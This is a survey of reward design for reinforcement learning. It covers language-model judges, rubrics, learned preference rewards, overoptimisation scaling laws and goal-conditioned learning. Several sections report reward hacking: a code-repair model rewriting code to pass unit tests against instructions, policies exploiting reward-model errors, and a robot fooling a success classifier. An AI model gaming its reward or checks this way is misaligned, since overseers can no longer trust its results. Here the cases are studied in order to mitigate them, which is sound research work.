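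The business has kept growing. In July 2026 Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Two days later, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported that Mercor, a large supplier of training data, was buying the environment company Deeptune. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. It pays around two thirds of its revenue to contractors, including lawyers, doctors and researchers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information. These figures cover all of Mercor's data work, but much of this supply still appears to consist of paying experts for their time.

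Checking the work is difficult even when there is money to pay for it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and controlling quality were harder than finding the experts. A grader usually needs many revisions before a model stops finding ways around it. One researcher complained that many of the website copies on sale were too buggy to be useful.

### Reward code written by language models

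Language models may take over some of this labour. In Eureka, an early example published in 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote a batch of candidate reward functions, a simulator trained a policy with each, and GPT-4 used the training statistics to improve on the best one. On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, the final reward function produced a better policy than a reward function written by human experts did. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also had the model choose how much to vary physical properties such as friction in the simulator, so that the policy would work on a real robot.

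Eureka automated the writing of the detailed reward that guides a robot from moment to moment, but it still ranked its candidate rewards using a separate, human-supplied measure of success for each task. Newer systems for language models automate that measure as well.

Software repositories are a good source of tasks for these environments. Programmers report a bug as an *issue* and propose a fix in a *pull request*. An environment can start with the code from before the fix and ask the model to repair it. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it show whether the bug is gone, and tests that passed both times show whether anything else broke. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the tests took too long to run. A year later, *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another Chinese language model, described more than 10,000 of these environments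 in nine programming languages. A program determines how to install and test each repository, and a language model writes the code that reads the test results.

*SWE-Universe* (2026) aims to build a million environments and has a model do more of the work. For each pull request, an agent builds both the environment and the program that verifies a solution. It succeeds on 78.44% of the cases in its developers' own benchmark. *EnvScaler* (2026) generates environments instead of extracting them from repositories, for about $1 each. Each scenario (a starting state, a task and rules for checking the outcome) adds about $0.06. Human-built tasks start at around $200, though they are probably much more realistic.

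Environments generated by language models are often broken. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined websites that a language model had generated for training, and found a working sequence of actions within a length limit for only 48.6% of the tasks. Simple rule-based checks missed many of the faults that made tasks impossible, as did a single review by a language model. These faults affect training because a policy that fails gets the same score whether it made a mistake or the website had no working "submit" button. Training on verified websites produced better policies than training on the raw ones, and adding rewards for measurable progress towards the goal produced the best policies. Models can produce environments in bulk, but how much work this saves depends on how well the environments are checked.

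### An exact-match reward that did badly on exact match

Even when the task is sound and the answer is known, a designer has to decide which responses count as matching it. Jayadas and colleagues tested this choice on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often in several steps, because one page may name the person or place the model has to look up next.

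They compared three rewards and kept everything else the same. *Exact match* gives 1 if the answer matches a reference answer, ignoring minor differences in form, and 0 otherwise. *Token-F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Johann Sebastian Bach" and the model answers "Sebastian Bach", both of its words are correct and it has two of the three reference words, so it scores 0.8. Exact match would give it 0. The third reward is token-F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a properly formatted answer, even one with no correct words.

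Exact match is the usual reward in mathematics, but models trained on it for up to 180 steps came last with all three random seeds, even when the final evaluation measured exact matches. Averaged over the seeds, they got 27.1% of answers exactly right on seven sets of test questions, compared with 30.5% for models trained on token-F1 and 30.7% for those trained on token-F1 with the minimum for format. All the trained models did much better than the untrained model, which scored 9.2%.

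Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the cause is groups in which no attempt succeeded. Early in training, fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly, and each group had only five attempts. If every question had been equally hard, about four groups in five would have contained no match and taught the model nothing, whereas partial credit can still rank five wrong answers. They could not test this directly because they did not record the spread of rewards within groups. They also point out that larger groups might solve the problem just as well.

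On questions that needed several searches, the models trained on exact match also ended 22.8% of attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% with the minimum for format. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the most successful number of searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate. Under exact match, a wrong answer gets the same reward as no answer, so the reward does little to encourage the model to stop searching and answer.

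This result comes from one small model and three seeds, and the ranking is less clear in longer runs. When each seed ran to its full length, exact match came last in only two of the three. The researchers also picked the best version of each model using the same questions they used to report its score, which inflates all the figures. Other experiments give conflicting results on partial credit. Li and colleagues found no reliable gain from it in programming, and Jayadas and colleagues cite work on larger search agents in which token-F1 did worse than exact match because the model stopped answering. Verma recommends partial credit when the reward stays at zero, but also reports a search agent that collapsed when token-F1 was its only reward. So far, designers seem to need experiments to find out which rule suits their model and task.

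### Qualities that no test measures

A program can check a result completely and still miss much of what people wanted. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair faulty code, using unit tests as the reward. The model learned to pass the tests by rewriting the code from scratch, despite instructions not to. A programmer who has to review and maintain the code would usually prefer a small correction.

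Damani and colleagues dealt with this by adding human examples. They trained a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell human repairs from the model's. The reward was the test result multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the repair. A repair that passes and looks 70% likely to be human gets a reward of 0.7, and one that fails gets 0 however human it looks. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the changes stayed about as small as those people make. The method needs human repairs to learn from, and the training set had 22,000 examples.

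There may be no test that a program can run to check an essay or a piece of advice. In DeepSeek's experiments, training on checkable tasks did little for such requests. During R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two benchmarks of how well people would like a model's answers, its score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 on one and fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on the other. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

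For general requests, the researchers therefore used reward models, which they had avoided in mathematics. They trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers, with DeepSeek-V3 judging which answer in each pair was better, and a separate one for safety. With these rewards and more training on examples, the finished R1 scored 87.6 and 92.3 on the same two benchmarks. But the researchers used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

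## The view that rewards should be learned from human judgement

People who could not define a good essay can usually tell which of two essays is better. The same is true of many physical tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward something other than a scrambled egg. Some researchers therefore train a reward model on human judgements. DeepSeek's researchers did this for general requests but not for mathematics.

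This approach requires collecting human judgements instead of writing a reward by hand. Its main weakness is that the reward model predicts reliably only for behaviour similar to what people have already judged, and training changes the behaviour.

### Working backwards from behaviour

An older idea is to infer the reward from what an expert does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the expert's behaviour is optimal and look for a reward function that it maximises. Many reward functions fit, including one that is zero everywhere, which explains nothing because it makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore choose a reward function that separates the expert's behaviour as clearly as possible from worse behaviour.

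Learning from demonstrations requires an expert who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that people cannot easily demonstrate how to control a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to rewards a designer has already written. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and it might drive straight in if it took the reward literally.

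Suppose φ lists how much of each terrain a route crosses, and w lists the value of each terrain. The chance that a designer whose true values are w* writes down the values w′ is proportional to

exp(c · w*·φ′)

where φ′ is the average terrain on the routes that w′ produces on the training map, and c measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The training map has no lava, so the entry for lava in φ′ is zero whatever the designer wrote. The written reward therefore gives the robot no information about the value of lava. The robot then plans for the worst of the reward functions that are still plausible, and drives around it.

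In small simulated worlds, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when the written reward scored each square by whether a classifier labelled it grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to use those labels to infer a reward based on the raw readings, which is harder because the two aren't linearly related. The same caution would make it avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method is also hard to use in complex environments because it has to solve a planning problem to work out which rewards are plausible, and someone still has to write the first reward.

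### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most later work asks people for something simpler, which is to say which of two attempts they prefer. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when they compared attempts than when they gave each one a score. Comparisons aren't rewards, however, so the researchers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952. If a network gives attempts A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

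P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable. For each comparison, the *loss* to minimise is

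loss = −log P(the preferred attempt over the other)

If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person chose B, which the network thought had an 18% chance, the loss is about 1.70. The correction to the two scores is proportional to the probability the network gave to the option the person rejected, so it is about four and a half times as large when the person chooses B as when they choose A. After training on many comparisons, the network can score attempts that nobody has looked at, and reinforcement learning can use those scores as rewards.

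For a language model, an attempt is usually a whole answer. Christiano and colleagues used short video clips, and the score of a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. They also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability in the example from 0.82 to 0.79 and limits how much a mistaken choice affects the network's training.

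### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted and trained on rewards predicted by a reward model, people compared pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a person took three to five seconds to compare a pair. The researchers tested this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which have a known reward that they hid from the policy and used only to measure its progress.

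Policies trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on the robot tasks as policies trained on the real reward. For one simulated robot, called Ant, human comparisons worked better than the same number of comparisons generated from the real reward. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this preference guided learning well.

Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy did better than one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

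The researchers then tried behaviour for which they had no reward. One example was doing backflips and landing upright, and it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward for that. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do it after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

People judged less than 1% of what the policies did. For an Atari game, five hours of comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Developers now pay far more for a single language-model task, between $200 and $2,000, though choosing between two video game clips takes no expertise.

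### Which comparisons, and when

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. One part was how they chose pairs of clips for people to compare. They trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This is active learning in the sense of choosing which data to label. It helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

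The timing of the comparisons mattered much more. In another test, people compared clips only from the beginning of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the real reward from the early clips, and as the policy changed, it reached situations that those clips didn't cover.

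A learned reward can therefore itself depend on active data collection. People may have to keep judging what the current policy does, in addition to letting the policy gather its own experience. Fewer judgements are needed as training continues. Christiano and colleagues asked for about half as many comparisons per step once training had run twice as long.

### A robot that learned from photographs

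This is more pressing with real robots, because every attempt takes time. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked for pictures of success instead of comparisons. A user supplies about 80 photographs of a successful result, such as a mug standing on a coaster. A network called a classifier learns to estimate the probability that an image shows success, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability.

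A simple version of learning rewards from human judgement fails badly. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that was supposed to push an object onto a marker. Instead, it moved its arm into an odd position, and the classifier used to judge success gave a success probability of 1.0 because its training images included no similar failures.

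Singh and colleagues combined two remedies. They used images from the robot's own attempts as examples of failure, so the classifier kept learning about the robot's recent behaviour. At regular intervals, they also asked the user whether one recent image showed a success, choosing the image that the classifier rated most likely to show one. This worked better than choosing the images about which the classifier was least certain. Because the robot is trained to reach highly rated images, undeserved high ratings do the most harm, and asking about the top-rated images is the quickest way to find them.

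| Task | Questions to the user | Robot time | Simple classifier | Questions only | Own attempts as failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | about 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | about 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | about 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The percentages are success rates over ten trials, so they are rough, but the gap between the simple classifier and the full method is large. The cloth task also shows why someone might prefer a learned reward. For comparison, Singh and colleagues hand-wrote a reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The gripper went straight to that position, and the cloth did not end up over the box. On the bookshelf, which had several free slots, the robot usually chose the nearest. A single target photograph would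 have limited it to one slot.

### Judging work that is too hard to judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned these ideas into a research programme for making AI systems do what their users intend. The programme assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. If both are true, people can train agents to do things that people cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They think judging is again easier than answering if the agent also has to explain its answer.

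Some results are too long or too technical for anyone to judge without help. For these, Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*, in which people use agents they have already trained to help them judge the next agent's work. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar and another follows how the characters develop. Each helper's job is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers with ordinary reward models.

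Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up along the way. A helper that overlooks plot holes would train the novelist to ignore them. If nobody thinks to check some aspect of the novel, the novelist could do anything with it.

They also expected problems with the cost of feedback, situations unlike the training data, and mistakes too serious to make even once. They called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the approach, citing an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. They therefore recommended collecting human feedback throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did.

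### Rubrics and AI judges

By 2026, language models were doing much of the judging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists three sources of reward: programs, preference reward models, and language models that follow a rubric. It still uses preference models as the main reward for open-ended tasks, whose results no program can check.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one particular request, each with a weight. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe the usual calculation. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

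r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advice to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication and −4 for naming a drug dose without a warning. An answer that recommends emergency care but also names a dose without a warning gets 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 8, or 0.125. People can read and argue about such a rubric, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. But someone has to write it, which is part of the work that learned rewards were meant to save.

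Plesner and colleagues tested how good the judge has to be. They trained small Qwen3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on medical, legal and financial questions using various judges, then had three leading models grade the results. On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20, an expensive judge, and 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap one. Gemma's grading cost about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three final graders, cost $133.20 for the same number, partly because it considered each criterion separately. It was too expensive to use in training, so the study did not test whether it would have produced a better model.

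A judge's agreement with the final graders predicted poorly how useful it was for training. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok did, but the model it trained scored only 0.37. When the 8-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, it agreed with the final graders about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the hard medical questions, yet it finished training worse than it had started. Training with one very weak judge also left the smallest model well below its starting score.

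Part of the explanation may be that Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The final graders were language models, which may share blind spots with the judges. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a policy trained against a reward model comes to exploit the model's mistakes. Using human judges would have required a huge number of comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. The policy trained only on a smaller model's score, called the proxy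 reward.

Gao and colleagues increased optimization against the proxy using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured each method's distance from the original policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

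The proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. Simple formulas fit the true gain well:

| Method | True gain | Peak | Gain at the peak | All gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | d = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

Here α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The last three columns come from setting the slope, and then the gain, to zero in the formulas. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. If α is 1 and β is 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d ≈ 2.7, with a gain of about 1.36, and returns to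 its starting value at d ≈ 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still fit the results. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

Random error explains only part of the damage. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus random error, both normally distributed, and the error varies as much as the true score does. Then only half of any rise in the proxy is real, so the policy improves less than it seems to, but it never gets worse. To explain the fall in the true score, Gao and colleagues point to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding words long after they stop helping.

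Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger and smaller policies peaked at nearly the same distance. The true score came from another network, so the curves leave out an important source of error. If people prefer answers that only look right, the true score in a real application is wrong as well.

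Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation and its relatives train the policy directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits them too.

### KL penalties and ensembles

The standard response is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. Without it, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty acted like stopping training early. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. The penalty can keep a policy from moving past the point where the true score peaks, but in these experiments it didn't raise the peak. Gao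 and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Another remedy is to train several reward models, an *ensemble*, and combine their scores, so that the policy gains less from a mistake that only one of them makes. Christiano and colleagues already averaged the scores of an ensemble. This can't remove a mistake that all the models share, which is likely if they learned from similar comparisons. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes its own reward model, describes ensembles as only partial protection and methods based on uncertainty estimates as hard to apply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, cites a 2024 paper whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

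### More comparisons or fresher ones

If the reward model's mistakes come from a shortage of data, the obvious answer is to collect more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this helps. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

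If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random answers is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers. But M comparisons can rank only about √(2M) answers against one another, so a larger K doesn't help once the policy has no more information about which answers are better.

Under the law, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. The law also gives designers a rule for setting the KL budget, which can rise by about 0.7 each time the data doubles. Gao and colleagues' curves did not provide such a rule, since their coefficients changed with the amount of data in no clear pattern.

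Aouad and colleagues tested the law on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96% when a third of the labels were flipped. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. For the smallest reward model, though, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the law's exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

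The theory also assumes that people choose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. It therefore doesn't cover fresh comparisons of what the policy has recently produced, the kind that made such a difference in Pong. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of these from their own formula. Suppose the designers split a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

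k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the labels over k rounds adds βd log k to the gain. In the earlier example, using four rounds instead of one would raise the gain at d ≈ 2.7 from 1.36 to about 3.2. This result is calculated, not measured, and the formula must fail for large k because it predicts unlimited gains as rounds get shorter. Refreshing the labels also doesn't change the losses from ordinary noise.

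Collecting new human labels for every round is expensive, but part of the reward can be updated without them. The discriminator that Damani and colleagues used for repairing code learns throughout training to distinguish the policy's latest outputs from a fixed set of human examples, much as Singh and colleagues' classifier learned from the robot's latest attempts. Damani and colleagues also used this method for short stories, multiplying the discriminator's score by the verdict of an AI judge that compared each story with a human one. A different, stronger judge preferred the model's stories to human ones 2% of the time before this training and 22% after. Training on the first judge's verdict alone also raised the win rate, but made the stories more alike and less like human writing. The discriminator needed 25,000 human stories, and it stayed useful only because the policy kept producing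 new stories for it to compare with them.

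## The view that agents should set their own goals and learn from stored data

Written and learned rewards both require human work for every new kind of task, and with either one the policy usually keeps gathering experience as it trains. Levine proposed in 2021 to drop both requirements. The agent learns to bring about any outcome that its data show to be possible, instead of maximising a user-supplied reward. It learns offline, from experience that it or other agents have already stored.

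Levine imagines a robot that does what users ask and practises producing other outcomes in its spare time. Few owners would let a commercial robot play with its surroundings, so it would learn from recordings of its experience instead. If it once knocked over a cup while reaching for a plate, the recording shows how to move a cup. An offline algorithm can use experience from any source, so even a robot that spends all its time on users' tasks could learn about other outcomes "virtually". Levine would still have the robot finish with some practice in the real world. The same scheme could apply to any system with well-defined actions, such as a dialogue program or one that manages a warehouse.

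The most direct version trains a *goal-conditioned policy* π(a|s, g), which receives a goal g along with the current state s. The reward depends only on whether the agent reaches g, so the same reward rule applies to every goal.

Levine also mentions learning skills by maximising *mutual information*. The agent receives a random code at the start of each episode and has to act so that the code can be identified from the resulting states. If there are eight equally likely codes and the states always identify the right one, the mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the agent must have learned eight distinguishable behaviours. These behaviours may not be useful, and a user still has to find out which one each code produces.

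### Turning failures into successes

An agent with distant goals will rarely reach them at first, so a reward for success gives it almost nothing to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further right. Their method, *hindsight relabelling*, stores each attempt a second time with the state it reached as its goal, and recalculates the rewards.

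Suppose a robot has to push a box along a line of numbered squares, from square 0 to the goal, square 5. Each push earns a reward of −1 unless it leaves the box on the goal. After five pushes, the box is on square 3.

| Push | Box moves | Reward with goal 5 | Reward with goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 |

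With the original goal, every push gets the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish good pushes from bad ones. With goal 3, the last push gets a reward of 0, and the algorithm can work backwards from it. Ignoring the discount, pushing right is worth 0 from square 2 and −1 from square 1. Pushing left from square 2 gives a reward of −1 and leads to square 1, so it is worth −2, and the algorithm learns that the third push was a mistake. The value network also takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching square 3 can help with reaching square 5.

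Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects what the agent chooses, not how the box moves. But the current policy would not choose the recorded pushes for goal 3, so the method needs an off-policy algorithm.

A simpler variant, *goal-conditioned supervised learning*, copies the actions in relabelled attempts. In the example, the robot pushed the box from square 2 once to the left and once to the right, so a policy that copied these actions would push left half the time. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises this kind of training because it treats every attempt as a success at reaching some goal and never penalises the actions that failed to reach the original one.

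Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target pattern. An ordinary algorithm solved it for patterns of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it for 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ patterns. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. The basic algorithm learned none of these tasks. With relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly, and the policies also worked on a real arm. A plain reward for success gave better results than one the researchers had shaped to guide the arm.

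People still had to decide what counted as a goal. The researchers defined it by the object's position, within a tolerance, and ignored everything else about the scene.

### Practising on recordings

Andrychowicz and colleagues' agents kept collecting new data as they learned. Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021), a team that included Levine, tried to avoid this as well. In *Actionable Models*, they trained a policy for real robots on camera images from earlier tasks and treated every state in the recordings as a possible goal. They wrote no task rewards, and the robots collected no new data during training.

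Relabelling alone generally failed in this setting. After relabelling, the recordings show only actions that led to the goal, so the value function can overrate actions that nobody tried. Chebotar and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

loss = E[(Q(s, a, g) − y)² + Q(s, ã, g)²]

The target y is 1 if the next state is the goal, and otherwise the discounted value of the next state. ã is an untried action, chosen more often if its current value is high, and the second term pushes that value towards zero. This is deliberately pessimistic because it treats any departure from the recordings as a failure, even if the robot could have recovered and reached the goal.

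The researchers also wanted the robot to complete tasks that no single recording showed. Suppose one recording ends with an open drawer, and another starts there and ends with a block inside it. If the goal is the block in the drawer, *goal chaining* assigns the end of the first recording the value that the network has learned for reaching the goal from an open drawer. Training then passes that value back to the start of the recording. Goal chaining significantly improved performance on longer tasks. The policy also learned skills that worked with unfamiliar objects and scenes.

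### Learning which states follow which

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the value calculation with a classification task. A network sees a state, an action and a second state, and has to say whether the second state came later in the same attempt. For a true pair, a computer picks a later moment at random, favouring near moments over distant ones in line with the discount γ. For a false pair, it takes a state from elsewhere in the data. The loss is

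loss = −E[log σ(f(s, a, s⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, s⁻)))]

Here s⁺ is a true later state, s⁻ is a random one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the score f into a probability. The score is the inner product of two learned vectors, φ(s, a) for the present and ψ(g) for the possible future. With equal numbers of true and false pairs, the best possible score is

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of finding g at the randomly chosen later moment and p(g) is how common g is in the data overall.

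This score works as a value function because p(g | s, a) is a Q-value. If the reward at each step is (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal, the discounted sum of rewards equals the probability that the agent is at the goal at a later moment chosen in this way. The remaining factor, p(g), is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. For example, if a door accounts for 1% of all states in the data, 2% of the states after a left turn and 0.5% of those after a right turn, the scores are log 2 ≈ 0.69 for left and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for right. An agent whose goal is the door should therefore turn left.

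The probabilities describe what past policies did while pursuing a mixture of goals, not what the best policy for this goal would do. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore repeatedly train the classifier, shift the policy towards actions with higher scores, and collect more attempts. They proved convergence only for a version that discards some of the training examples. The method could also beat earlier ones in offline tests on standard goal-reaching tasks, sometimes by a wide margin.

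### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

LeCun argued that a reward contains too little information to train a large network. Contrastive learning offers a way around this because every pair of moments in an attempt provides a training example, whether or not the attempt succeeded. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether this lets contrastive learning use much deeper networks than the two to five layers usual in this field.

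The agents learned in simulation, without demonstrations or task rewards, to move a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid to goals they were given. The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal. Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times higher than 4-layer networks on arm tasks, over 20 times higher in some long mazes and over 50 times higher on humanoid tasks. The largest multiples are partly due to the 4-layer networks' very low scores, since a score capped at 1,000 can grow fiftyfold only from 20 or less.

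Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. With 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. The score in that maze was still rising at 1,024 layers, although the policy itself had only 512 because training a deeper one was unstable. Depth also helped the networks learn the layout of a maze. A 4-layer network assigned values to positions mostly according to their straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, while a 64-layer network's values followed the route around it. This somewhat supports Levine's claim that learning to reach many outcomes teaches an agent how its world works, though these worlds are very simple.

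The study used no task rewards, but its agents still collected new data by exploring throughout training. In one experiment, a single network collected all the data, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, so extra layers could not make up for poor coverage in the data. On a benchmark of stored data, Wang and colleagues found little evidence that depth helped, and 4 layers often gave the best result.

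### Distant goals, and staying there

Even the deep networks had trouble with long routes. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, put part of the blame on the contrastive loss, which spreads states evenly through the learned space and so pushes similar states apart. Their alternative borrows from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until something happens. The network predicts the arrival time T, and the value is

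Q = −Σ γ^t P(T > t)

which is the expected discounted wait, with a minus sign. If γ is 0.9, an action that always leads to the goal after two steps is worth −(1 + 0.9) = −1.9. An action that leads there at once half the time and otherwise never is worth −5.

When the researchers made a standard maze four times larger and gave both methods a billion steps of experience, contrastive learning fell below 30% success and the new method stayed above 80%. In the first version of the method, however, the humanoid reached its goal in every test episode by lunging at full speed and then fell over, which still satisfied the objective. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the objective to require the agent to match the goal for several steps in a row, and the humanoid learned to slow down and stay upright for much longer.

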